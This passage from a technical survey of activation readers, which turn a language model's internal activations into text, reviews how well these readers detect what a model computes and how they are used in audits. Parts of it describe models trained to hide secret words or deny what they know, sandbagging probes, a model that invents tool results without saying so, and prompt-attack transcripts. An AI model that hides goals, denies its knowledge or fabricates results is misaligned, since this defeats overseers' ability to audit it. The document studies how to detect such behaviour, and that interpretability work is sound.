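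Another test is about why the source model got a question wrong. The model answers 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct option, then one in which the square marks a wrong option. A judge has to tell from the reader's description whether the square caused the mistake. None of the changes clearly improved this score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

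Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, including the score for finding a word that the source model had been trained to hide. Others fell even as reconstruction improved, including those for dating books and for naming the method used to reach a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful to an auditor are replaced by details more useful to the reconstructor. A builder should therefore save copies of the reader at several stages of training and choose between them using tests that resemble the intended use.

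Giving the reader more activations can also lead it to copy the source text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the reader activations from 12 consecutive positions, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the original reader. A reconstructor given the text's last 12 tokens instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. Much of that reader's reconstruction score could therefore come from quoting a few words that an auditor already has.

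## Checking where the text's information comes from

A reader can give a correct answer without revealing anything about what the source model was doing. Suppose someone gives a reader the carrot activation, asks which animal the next line will mention, and gets the answer "a rabbit". The answer could have come from any of four sources:

- The question's wording. The word "animal" rules out most answers, and the generator may have learned in training which answers are common.
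- The generator's own knowledge. It has learned that rabbits eat carrots.
- Input text recovered from the activation. The generator may have recovered the line about the carrot and then found a rhyme for "grab it" itself.
- Something the source model computed. The model may already have settled on "rabbit".

Most users want the last of these. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call such information *privileged*, meaning someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

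### A test for each source

| Possible source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The question's wording | Ask the question without an activation | Accuracy barely falls |
| The generator's knowledge | Ask about facts on which the two models differ | The answer matches what the generator knows |
| Recovered input text | Give a language model the source text instead of the activation | It does as well as the reader |
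| The source model's computation | Keep the text the same but change the model's internal state | The answer changes to match |

A reader may do badly on the first test simply because it was always given a vector in training and has never seen an empty slot. A *shuffled activation*, taken from another test example, avoids this problem by filling the slot with a vector of the usual kind. If the answers are just as good with shuffled activations, they don't depend on the activation. Yamamoto and colleagues ran both tests on their reader for an image generator, and the reader lost about as much accuracy with an activation from another image as with none.

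The text-only baseline is harder to interpret. If it does as well as the reader, the source text was enough to answer the question, but the reader may still have used something other than the text. The source model may have drawn the same conclusion from the text as the baseline did, and the reader may have found that conclusion in the activation.

### What a difference in loss can show

Suppose a reader's average loss is 2.0 nats per token with matched activations and 2.3 with shuffled ones (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The matched activations lower the loss by 0.3 nats per token, which makes each correct token about 35% more probable on average, since e^0.3 is 1.35. Over a 20-token answer the difference is 6 nats, which makes the whole answer about 400 times as probable. A reader with a closed gate would have the same loss in both cases.

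The 0.3-nat difference shows that the reader uses the activation, but not whether the reader is recovering text from it or using something the source model computed. The further controls below, also with invented numbers, help distinguish these two possibilities.

| What the generator receives | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| The matched activation | 2.00 |
| An activation from another text on the same topic | 2.10 |
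| No activation | 2.25 |
| An activation from a random text | 2.30 |
| The source text, without an activation | 1.90 |

A random activation gives a higher loss than no activation, because a generator that relies on its activation will confidently describe the wrong text. About 0.05 nats of the 0.3-nat improvement over a random activation may therefore reflect the harm from misleading activations. An activation from another text on the same topic recovers 0.2 of the 0.3 nats, so most of the benefit comes from information about the topic. Giving the generator the source text produces the lowest loss, so text recovered from the activation could account for everything the generator predicted correctly.

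If the loss with the source text were 2.2 instead, the activation would seem to supply something that the text doesn't. But that conclusion would require a comparison with a text-only model trained the same way on the same questions. Otherwise, the reader might do better only because it had learned the expected style of answer.

### Benchmarks that don't need activations

Li and colleagues ran the text-only test on the six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used to evaluate *Patchscopes* and LatentQA. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the input text and the question, with no activation and no extra training. To test whether text recovered from activations would be enough, they trained another Llama model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations, then gave the reproduction and the question to the ordinary Llama model. An answer counted as correct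 if the right word appeared within 20 tokens.

| Question | LatentQA reader | Patchscopes | Original text only | Recovered text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 31% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 21% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 41% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 32% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 28% | 43% | 42% |
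| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% | 64% |

The LatentQA reader did significantly better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes. This could be a sign of privileged information, but the 20-token limit also favours a reader trained to give short answers. On a second model, Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68% and the LatentQA reader 61%.

These results weaken the earlier evidence for trained readers. LatentQA's large lead over linear probes came from the same six kinds of question, which a model can answer equally well without any activations. The questions can still show whether the activations contain information about the input, but they can't show that a reader has found anything the source model added.

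The case for text inversion is weaker when the reader receives only one activation. Text recovered from a single activation gave an average accuracy of about 31% with the better of two inversion models, compared with 38% for *Patchscopes*. However, *Patchscopes* got credit if the answer appeared with any insertion layer. With one fixed pair of layers, its average was about 10%.

### Facts that only one model knows

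A stricter test uses facts that the source model has learned and the generator hasn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned source models on biographies and interviews of invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They made three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fit stereotypes associated with the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the facts, so nobody could guess a food or a country from general knowledge.

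In the first version, the LatentQA reader identified the country correctly 72% of the time. In the second, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the source model had learned. In the third, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The 72% therefore came mostly from guessing a country from a name. An untrained model given only the text could also do this, though with only 36% accuracy.

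Next, they reversed the arrangement by training the generator on made-up facts and having it read the activations of an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. A generator that reported only what was in those activations should have recovered none of the facts, but LatentQA averaged about 27% across the six kinds of fact. When the source model had been trained on the facts, the average was about 24%.

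The reversed test is less conclusive than it looks. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so guessing would be right at least a tenth of the time. A linear probe trained on the knowledgeable source model's activations averaged only 25% accuracy, which leaves little room for anything that reads those activations to do better.

The zeros in the third version are stronger evidence, but they have another possible explanation. Li and colleagues averaged their results over activations from the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers, and the source model may not retrieve a person's favourite food until a later layer. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had broader training, recovered a small share of the facts in the similar experiment described earlier. Readers can therefore sometimes report facts that only the source model has learned, but they do so unreliably, and the text of an answer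 doesn't show whether it is such a fact or a guess.

### The same words in different states

Another way to control for text inversion is to read an activation at words that stay the same while the source model's reasoning changes. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* did this with the incomplete maths problems described earlier and with points where Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. In the second experiment, the oracle received activations from a few tokens, such as a full stop followed by "Wait", and had to explain what the model was about to reconsider.

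About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300. In baselines with less text, a language model got none of 181 cases right when given only the words at the point of reading, and 51 right when also given the original problem.

They then took cases that the oracle had answered correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. In one case, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to the units digit, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the point where the activations were read. Across 15 edited examples, every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from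 that position, so nearby text could explain all of them.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reports some more favourable results. The oracle chose correctly among four kinds of change in reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given the same few words. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

In the more interesting steering experiment, the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to the source model's activations. At the lowest effective strength, the model's text was almost unchanged, and a language model reading it didn't detect the pirate theme, but the oracle did. Text inversion can't easily explain that, because the text contained no mention of pirates to recover. But a direction the researchers injected may be easier to read than a conclusion the model reaches on its own.

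### Silent arithmetic

Language models can solve some maths problems without writing out the steps, and a reader that revealed those hidden steps would be very useful for oversight. In 2026, researchers tested whether readers could do this, using about 900 easy competition problems. They made the source model answer immediately and took the activation at the last position before the answer. They then generated descriptions of these activations with the released autoencoder readers for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and used a language model to grade the descriptions.

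Few descriptions look as convincing as the one Gemma's reader produced for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems.

| | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
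| Description singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Description resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

We would expect the difference between right and wrong answers if the reader were recovering the problem and solving it itself, because steps that lead to a correct answer are easier to invent. We would also expect it if the source model reasoned coherently only when it succeeded.

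The researchers used several baselines, including the average activation, to separate these explanations. When they changed only the price of a can of soup in a single problem, the average over all the variants was closer to each activation than any of the three readers' reconstructions were. The descriptions were therefore too imprecise to track the numbers reliably, although Gemma's reconstructions reflected some of the differences.

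As another baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real description, but the best of ten did about as well. Choosing the best of ten requires the activation, but the choice conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about it. Judged by reconstruction, the real descriptions therefore added little to a good guess from the problem statement.

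The case that looked most like a real discovery was also ambiguous. When asked for the smallest *n* that makes both 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The reader's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. Correcting the description and steering Gemma with the resulting difference produced the right answer. However, Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the same mistake without the description. Across 65 candidate problems, steering with a problem's own correction worked 11 times and with another problem's correction 10 times, so merely disturbing the activation seems to have been enough.

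The researchers also tested an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given activations from the problem's text, the oracle reliably wrote good solutions, but it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. This is the study's clearest sign of a generator recovering a problem from the activations and solving it on its own.

The readers may not be the only cause of the weak results. These source models may do little reasoning without writing it down, or may do it after the layer the reader uses. A linear probe trained on limited data from that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1".

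### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The score used to train a reader by reconstruction also doesn't distinguish a description that explains an activation from one that merely identifies it. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation *faithful* if it gives an internal state the role that the state actually plays in producing the output. They imagine a description with two clauses, one saying that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

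The first clause identifies the activation, and the second says what the activation does. The reconstructor may need only the first. If so, the second could be deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the user's social class, without lowering the score. Intervening on the activation could distinguish these versions, because they predict different effects.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rabbit-to-mouse experiment does not answer this objection, even though changing a word in the description changed the reconstruction and then the rhyme. In their view, the reconstruction showed only that the word points to a particular direction, while the steering and the resulting change in the couplet tested what that direction does.

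They interpret Anthropic's experiments on removing claims from descriptions in the same way. Removing a true claim about the input harmed reconstruction most, followed by removing a false but related claim, then an unrelated false claim. They argue that if the score measured truth, removing a related false claim should have the same effect as removing an unrelated one. The order instead fits a score that measures how close a claim is to the right region of activation space, where true claims are usually the closest.

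The argument shows that reconstruction doesn't prove an explanation, but it doesn't establish how often the characterising clauses are wrong. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, researchers can use the difference to steer the source model and test the clause against the model's behaviour.

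### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï turns a related distinction into a measurement. *Identification* means telling which activation a description belongs to. *Discrimination* means telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. Both tests score an account c by how closely its reconstruction ĥ(c) matches the original activation h:

score(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

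The result is the share of rival descriptions that score lower than the true one, so guessing gives 50%. In the identification test, the rivals describe other conversations. In the discrimination test, another model creates the rivals by changing one claim in the true description, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" when the conversation was about trademark compliance.

These tests produced the results given at the start, a perfect score for identification and 60.2% for discrimination. The training objective helps explain the gap because it compares each reconstruction only with its own target and does not require a description to rule out a rival account.

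The geometry also matters. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and a one-token edit moved it by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. For two perpendicular turns, the cosines multiply:

cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ cos 22.06°

The edit therefore adds about 0.06 degrees to the error, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for accounts with one claim made false. Substituting an account of another conversation added 23.86 degrees. Even a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim.

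The 60.2% is limited evidence because Denamganaï treats the reader's description as true, although readers often invent details. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect the score to fall when another false claim replaces it. In the robustness study described earlier, few of the claims that a similar reader made for the same Qwen model were true of the text, so false original claims could have lowered the result considerably.

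The test also covers only claims that the conversation can settle. Denamganaï calls a claim *settled* by some evidence if it is true in every run of the model that would produce the same evidence. If an auditor already has the transcript, an activation can in principle help only with claims that the transcript doesn't settle. A monitor that reads the conversation might therefore get all of these comparisons right without a reader, but Denamganaï hasn't run that control.

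Denamganaï proposes testing claims about the model's own processing by steering the source model in two different ways while keeping the transcript unchanged. A monitor that reads only the text could then do no better than chance at telling which steering was used, so any higher accuracy would have to come from the activations. The pirate experiment was a small version of this design.

### When recovered text is useful

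Text inversion is a weaker objection to generators that receive one activation than to those that receive hundreds. The lower accuracy with text recovered from one activation suggests that a single vector preserves only part of a long text, which leaves the generator less material for working out an answer. What the vector preserves can also be informative. If the activation at the end of a long conversation still encodes one remark from its beginning, the source model has carried that remark forward, which an auditor couldn't tell from the transcript. Testing whether the model then uses the remark requires an intervention.

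Recovered text is also useful when the auditor doesn't already have it. In Pan and colleagues' persona test, the reader may simply have recovered the persona's name from the hidden instructions, but that would be enough for an auditor looking for hidden instructions. The text-only baseline should therefore contain the text the auditor will have in practice, not everything the source model processed.

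## Finding and reducing false statements

A generator can depend heavily on the activation and still make false statements, so training it to use the activation doesn't stop them. For example, the carrot description is right about the carrot and the playful verse, but it also quotes a header that isn't in the prompt.

Some false statements arise because the activation lacks detail. A single vector may carry the information that a text is about a Korean king but not which king. The generator then supplies a name anyway, because it learned from texts that name people and rarely saw a name marked as unavailable. If the activation leaves five possible kings, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the generator picks names in those proportions, it will be right only 28% of the time on average (0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1²). Two descriptions of the same activation will also agree on the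 name only 28% of the time, although both will mention a Korean king.

Training by reconstruction can make this worse by rewarding false details that are close to the truth. Suppose an activation of length 1 has a component of 0.8 for the theme and, at right angles to it, a component of 0.6 for the right king. If a description omits the king and the reconstructor rebuilds only the theme, the cosine is 0.8 and the error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the description names a different king, whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the right one, the overall cosine is 0.8² + 0.6² × 0.8 = 0.928 and the error falls to 0.14, so training rewards the wrong name more than no name. A truthful phrase such as "a king of that dynasty" might do at least as well, but training can reinforce it only if the reader happens to write it.

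### Claims about the input and claims about thinking

Readers can check a claim about the input, such as that a header reads "Foolish poetry!", against the transcript, but they usually can't check a claim about the source model's thinking, such as that it has planned a rhyme, this way. Nearly all the published error rates therefore cover claims about the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say theirs don't extend to claims about the model's thinking. The error rate for those claims could be higher or lower.

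Šekrst and Geld draw a comparison with choice-blindness experiments in psychology. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. These explanations were worded much like genuine ones. The researchers could tell they were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice, and auditors rarely have such a record of what a language model has inferred.

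### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their Claude Opus 4.6 reader on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each of the reader's descriptions into claims. Haiku then judged whether the text supported each claim and how specific the claim was. Haiku sometimes miscategorized claims, so the results are better read as trends than as exact rates.

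Claims about a text's theme, such as the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, the reader generated a claim that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers ran the reader on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. This result fits the five kings example, since a guess can change between descriptions while a well-encoded theme stays the same.

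As the previous section mentioned, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most on average. The effect was noisy in individual texts, so the reconstructor provides only weak evidence about whether any single claim is true. The experiment covered only claims about the input, so it provides no evidence that the reconstructor can be used to identify false claims about the source model's thinking.

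The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued in this study, and unsupported claims became more common in the smaller models that Lek and colleagues trained. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training should instead gradually remove the false ones. Lek and colleagues also tested four readers that Anthropic had released and found that between 76% (Gemma-3-27B) and 93% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the readers' claims were unsupported.

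These figures look worse partly because "unsupported" is broader than "false" and includes any claim that the source text neither states nor implies. A correct claim that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would probably be marked unsupported, because the prompt doesn't mention a rabbit. The two studies also used different models and judges, so they don't directly contradict each other. But neither gives any reason to expect longer training on reconstruction alone to solve the problem.

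### One description, claim by claim

The carrot description, which the reader wrote from the activation after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," shows how much these checks can verify.

| Claim in the description | Level | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The text is playful verse | Theme | Right |
| Someone grabs a carrot | Detail | Right |
| A line reads "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" | Quotation | Nearly right |
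| A header reads "Foolish poetry!" | Quotation | False but related |
| Someone is painting in a white jacket | Quotation | False and unrelated |
| The text's last word is "rabbit" | Detail | False |
| The verse will probably end with "rabbit" | Prediction | The prompt can't settle this |

The claim about the last word is the hardest to handle. It is false, because the line ends in "grab it", so a fact-checker would remove it. But it may be a garbled report of the sound of "grab it" or of the planned rhyme, which is what makes the description interesting. Deleting every false claim about the input could therefore delete useful evidence about the model.

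"Rabbit" appears in all five paragraphs of the description and the white jacket in only one. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because each word the generator writes influences the ones after it, so it can repeat an early mistake throughout the description. Repetition across fresh samples at the same position, or across descriptions from neighbouring tokens, would be better evidence. However, if the model settles on a rhyme only at the line break, a true claim about the rhyme might not appear in descriptions from earlier tokens. Recurrence is therefore a better test of claims about lasting features of a text than of claims about something that happens at a single point.

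Deleting claims would leave the same uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reconstruction error is 0.30, rises to 0.35 when the claim about the rabbit is deleted, and stays at 0.30 when the claim about the jacket is deleted. This would show that only the rabbit claim affects the reconstruction, but the result would be the same whether "rabbit" stood for a plan or a sound. Of these checks, only the steering experiment, in which an edited description changed the rhyme about half the time, tests what the model does next.

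### Questions that suggest their answers

When a reader is trained to answer questions, the wording of the question is another source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such readers from their autoencoder and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests a motive that the reader can confirm instead of having to identify one itself.

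The readers also confidently made up answers. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave the irrelevant answer that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their training recipe, which used a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

Broader training doesn't remove false statements, however. In the 2026 study of the released Qwen3 oracles, about half the answers were vague or generic, and the specific ones were often wrong. When the model was working out how many ways plates can be arranged in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". On arithmetic problems it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct result was 138 or −8,369. The researchers didn't check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

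When asked whether a problem was missing information, the oracle answered yes in 59% of the cases where the problem was complete. It almost always gave the same answer for the incomplete version, so its answer carried almost no information about which version the model had received.

Vague answers need a different check from invented ones. An answer such as "The model is unsure about its calculation" is hard to prove wrong because it would fit almost any maths problem. An auditor can test for vagueness by giving a judge the answer and several source texts and asking which text the answer belongs to. If the judge can't tell, the answer is too general to be useful, even if it is true.

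Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence because the reader has no question to build an answer around. For example, a mention of Russian in a description of an activation from an English conversation is much more surprising than a "yes" from a reader that was just asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

The advantage applies only to what the description mentions. Suppose an unprompted reader mentions Russian 20% of the time when the source model represents it and 1% of the time when it doesn't. A mention then multiplies the odds that the model represents Russian by 20, while the absence of a mention multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, which is very weak evidence against it. Asking a question is still the practical way to follow up on something specific, provided the auditor also asks it about activations where the answer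 should be "no".

### Rewarding answers that the source supports

Changing the reward can reduce false statements, but so far only partly. Flow-NLA, the denoising method from Lek and colleagues, lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% on Apertus-v1.5-8B. A blog post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, also changes the autoencoder's reward for this purpose.

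In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues took a different approach, *activation verbalization through preference optimization* (AVPO), which separates reading the activation from answering questions. The reader tries to rebuild the source text from one activation, without receiving a question. A separate frozen model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. When an answer is wrong, an auditor can check whether the rebuilt text contained the necessary information.

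The reader uses a Q-Former adapter and a LoRA on the generator. It first learns to reproduce about 166,000 short texts, none longer than 64 tokens, with the ordinary next-word loss. It then writes eight versions of each text, which receive the reward

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures whether the rebuilt text preserves the gist, and D whether it preserves a detail. For each, Qwen3-32B answers a question from the rebuilt text and then, in a separate step, grades the answer against the source. A compares the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts:

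A = 2 × (number shared) / (number in source + number in rebuilt text)

Suppose the source text is "Carl Reiner hosted the awards in 2002", which contains three such words. The version "Billy Crystal hosted the awards in 2002" shares only the year, so A = 2/(3 + 3) = 0.33. The version "A comedian hosted the awards in 2002" also shares only the year but adds no wrong names, so A = 2/(3 + 1) = 0.50. This term is higher when a name is left out than when one is invented, unlike the reconstruction reward in the example of the Korean king.

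Training continues with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse texts. For each activation, the pair consists of the versions with the highest and lowest rewards, z⁺ and z⁻. The rewards must differ by more than 0.2, A must be no lower for z⁺, and z⁺ can't be highly repetitive. With h for the activation, p for the reader in training and p₀ for a frozen copy from the start of the round, the loss is

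loss = −log σ( 0.1 × [ log p(z⁺|h)/p₀(z⁺|h) − log p(z⁻|h)/p₀(z⁻|h) ] )

The loss falls as z⁺ becomes more probable relative to z⁻ than it was in the frozen copy. The reader then writes new versions, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues retrained the earlier trained readers on the same texts. The overall score in the table is the average of G and D on ordinary test texts. The other columns come from the 250 patient summaries mentioned earlier, a kind of text none of the readers had trained on. Every reader uses Llama-3.1-8B as both source model and generator.

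| Reader | Overall score | Right name | Made-up name | Age within two years | Right sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.42 | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 0.48 | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.49 | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| AVPO before DPO | 0.46 | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.61 | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No activation or text | – | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

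The untrained readers, SelfIE and Patchscopes, had overall scores of only 0.12 and 0.03. DPO clearly helped the reader recover more of the source. Fine-tuning on the better texts alone barely helped, so the contrast with worse texts matters. The overall score may overstate the method's performance, though, because Qwen3-32B provided both the training rewards and the test grades.

The main result on hallucination is a fall in made-up names from about 90% to 10%. DPO didn't cause this fall. The rate was already 6% before DPO, probably because this reader, unlike the others, had never learned to answer every question. The training pairs may also do little to discourage invention. In the awards example, inventing a host lowers the reward by only 0.30 × 0.17 = 0.05, well below the 0.2 needed to form a pair.

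The rule for made-up names is also strict. It treats initials and placeholders such as "NAME_1" as hallucinations. The Activation Oracle sometimes gave these, so the rule exaggerates the difference between the readers.

DPO also made some results worse. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell to 70%, the same as with no information at all, and the share of highly repetitive texts rose from 0.6% to 28%. Descriptions can also be unfaithful even when they rarely include invented names. Before DPO, when given a summary about a 67-year-old woman who had trouble sleeping after her son's death, the reader left out her name but invented a two-year history of difficulty swallowing.

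The reward can miss errors of this kind. Qwen3-32B grades only the answers to two questions, so the reward doesn't penalize an invented symptom if neither question depends on it and it contains no name or number. More fundamentally, every score compares the output with the source text, so the method can't detect a false claim about what the source model was computing and doesn't reward the reader for reporting a true one.

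### An order of checks

These checks are ordered roughly from least to most compute. Ten descriptions at each of five positions already take about 25,000 tokens with the autoencoder's reader, so it makes sense to start with the few passages that matter most.

1. Resample. Generate about ten descriptions or answers from the same activation and keep the claims that appear in most of them. This removes guesses that vary, but not errors that training has built into the reader, as in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where a reader that started from false descriptions went on making false statements.

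2. Compare adjacent tokens. Read several positions before and after the one of interest. Trust recurring themes more than isolated details, but don't discard a claim about a sudden decision just because it appears only once.

3. Reword the question. Ask it neutrally, then in a form that suggests the opposite answer, and then about activations where the answer should be "no". If the answer follows the wording, discard it. An unprompted description has no question to reword, so this step doesn't apply to it.

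4. Verify against the input. Mark each claim about the text as right, nearly right or false, and treat a near miss as a clue to the theme. Many false details are a reason to distrust the reader's other specific claims, but a clean record on the input doesn't establish that its claims about thinking are true.

5. Corroborate with an independent method. Steer the source model, train a probe, change the prompt or search the training data, having first written down what each result would imply. A second reader trained on the same data may repeat the same mistake. Šekrst and Geld point out that this step is hardest for hidden goals and strategic deception, where the truth is known only in models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If no independent test is available, the claim remains a hypothesis, however often the reader repeats it.

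## Using an activation reader in an audit

An auditor tries to find out whether a language model has a hidden goal, withholds information, or has an odd, unexplained habit. To use an activation reader, the auditor runs the model on some prompts, then chooses a layer, a set of token positions, and whether to read the activations themselves or their differences from those of an earlier version of the model. The auditor then uses the generated descriptions to form a hypothesis and tests it by a method that doesn't depend on the reader.

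Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. During Anthropic's pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an activation reader on one case in which the model replied in Russian. Its descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

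They then counted language names in the descriptions from five cases, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently treat the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. Only retraining without them would show that they caused the behaviour, but the researchers had used the reader to work out what to search for.

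### Choosing what to read

Builders usually train an autoencoder's reader on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, but this isn't always the best layer to read. Bazzani and Mossing tested their layer-24 reader on six models that other researchers had trained to hide a word. The reader named the word more often when given activations from an early layer, which it had never been trained on. When they added a concept at layer 12, the reader described it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. It is therefore worth trying a few other layers, which requires no new training.

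The choice of position has a larger effect on how much compute an audit takes. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated about 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained prompt attacks, one contained lies, and one came from models hiding a word. Another language model judged whether each description, on its own, was about the threat. Most descriptions in one of the attack collections were judged to be about the threat, compared with about 1% to 30% in the other three collections. In the second attack collection, descriptions of tokens inside the injected instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to be judged to be about the threat as descriptions of other tokens.

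The researchers then compared ways of choosing positions before generating any descriptions. They tried 13 signals from the model's own computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token. A simple ranker that used only the structure of the chat, such as whose message a token was in and how far into the chat it appeared, did better than the best signal in 12 of 14 comparisons.

In this study, an audit succeeded if at least one description was about the threat. Compared with reading every position, reading only the 5% chosen by the ranker kept 99.5% of the success rate on injected instructions and 95.8% on hidden words. Reading random positions kept 76.1% and 59.4%. On lies, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, reading the ranker's choices kept 81.3%.

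An auditor shouldn't expect to match these figures on an unfamiliar threat. The ranker learned from labelled descriptions of the same kind of threat, which tended to appear in the same part of the conversation. The transcripts were also short, with medians of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% often meant only 4 to 13 positions. The judge checked whether a description was relevant, not whether it was true.

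Another way to cover more text is to average the activations over a window and read the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made hidden words harder to recover, because the word appeared mostly at the start of the assistant's turn and the average diluted it. But averaging helped detect fabrication. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions indicating that the result was invented, such as those mentioning "mock license records", became more common as the window widened, until it extended beyond the invented passage.

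### Models trained to hide something

Researchers often test readers on models that they have deliberately trained to keep a secret, since they then know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds:

- *Taboo* models, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that each give hints about a secret word but never say it.
- *User Gender* models, versions of Gemma-2-9B that act as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it.
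- *Secret Side Constraint* models, versions of Llama-3.3-70B that follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it.

When prompted for the secret, the model gave harmless replies. The Activation Oracle received the activations from the whole prompt, along with one direct question. The researchers wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

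The comparison results came from earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues, who had tuned a separate procedure for each task. Their *white-box* methods used the model's internals, and their *black-box* methods used only its inputs and outputs. On Taboo, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method. On Secret Side Constraint, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did better than the white-box methods on User Gender.

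The comparison with black-box methods was closer. The best black-box method had the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat it on two of the three tasks, so an auditor should try this simple method first. Secret Side Constraint is a weaker test of hidden knowledge than the other two tasks, because anyone who recognises the encoding can decode the instruction.

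The oracle scored 21%, so it was wrong about four times out of five, but an auditor can still look for a word that recurs across many prompts. Feeding the oracle a single token's activation improved the Taboo score, so using the whole prompt's activations probably understates what it can do.

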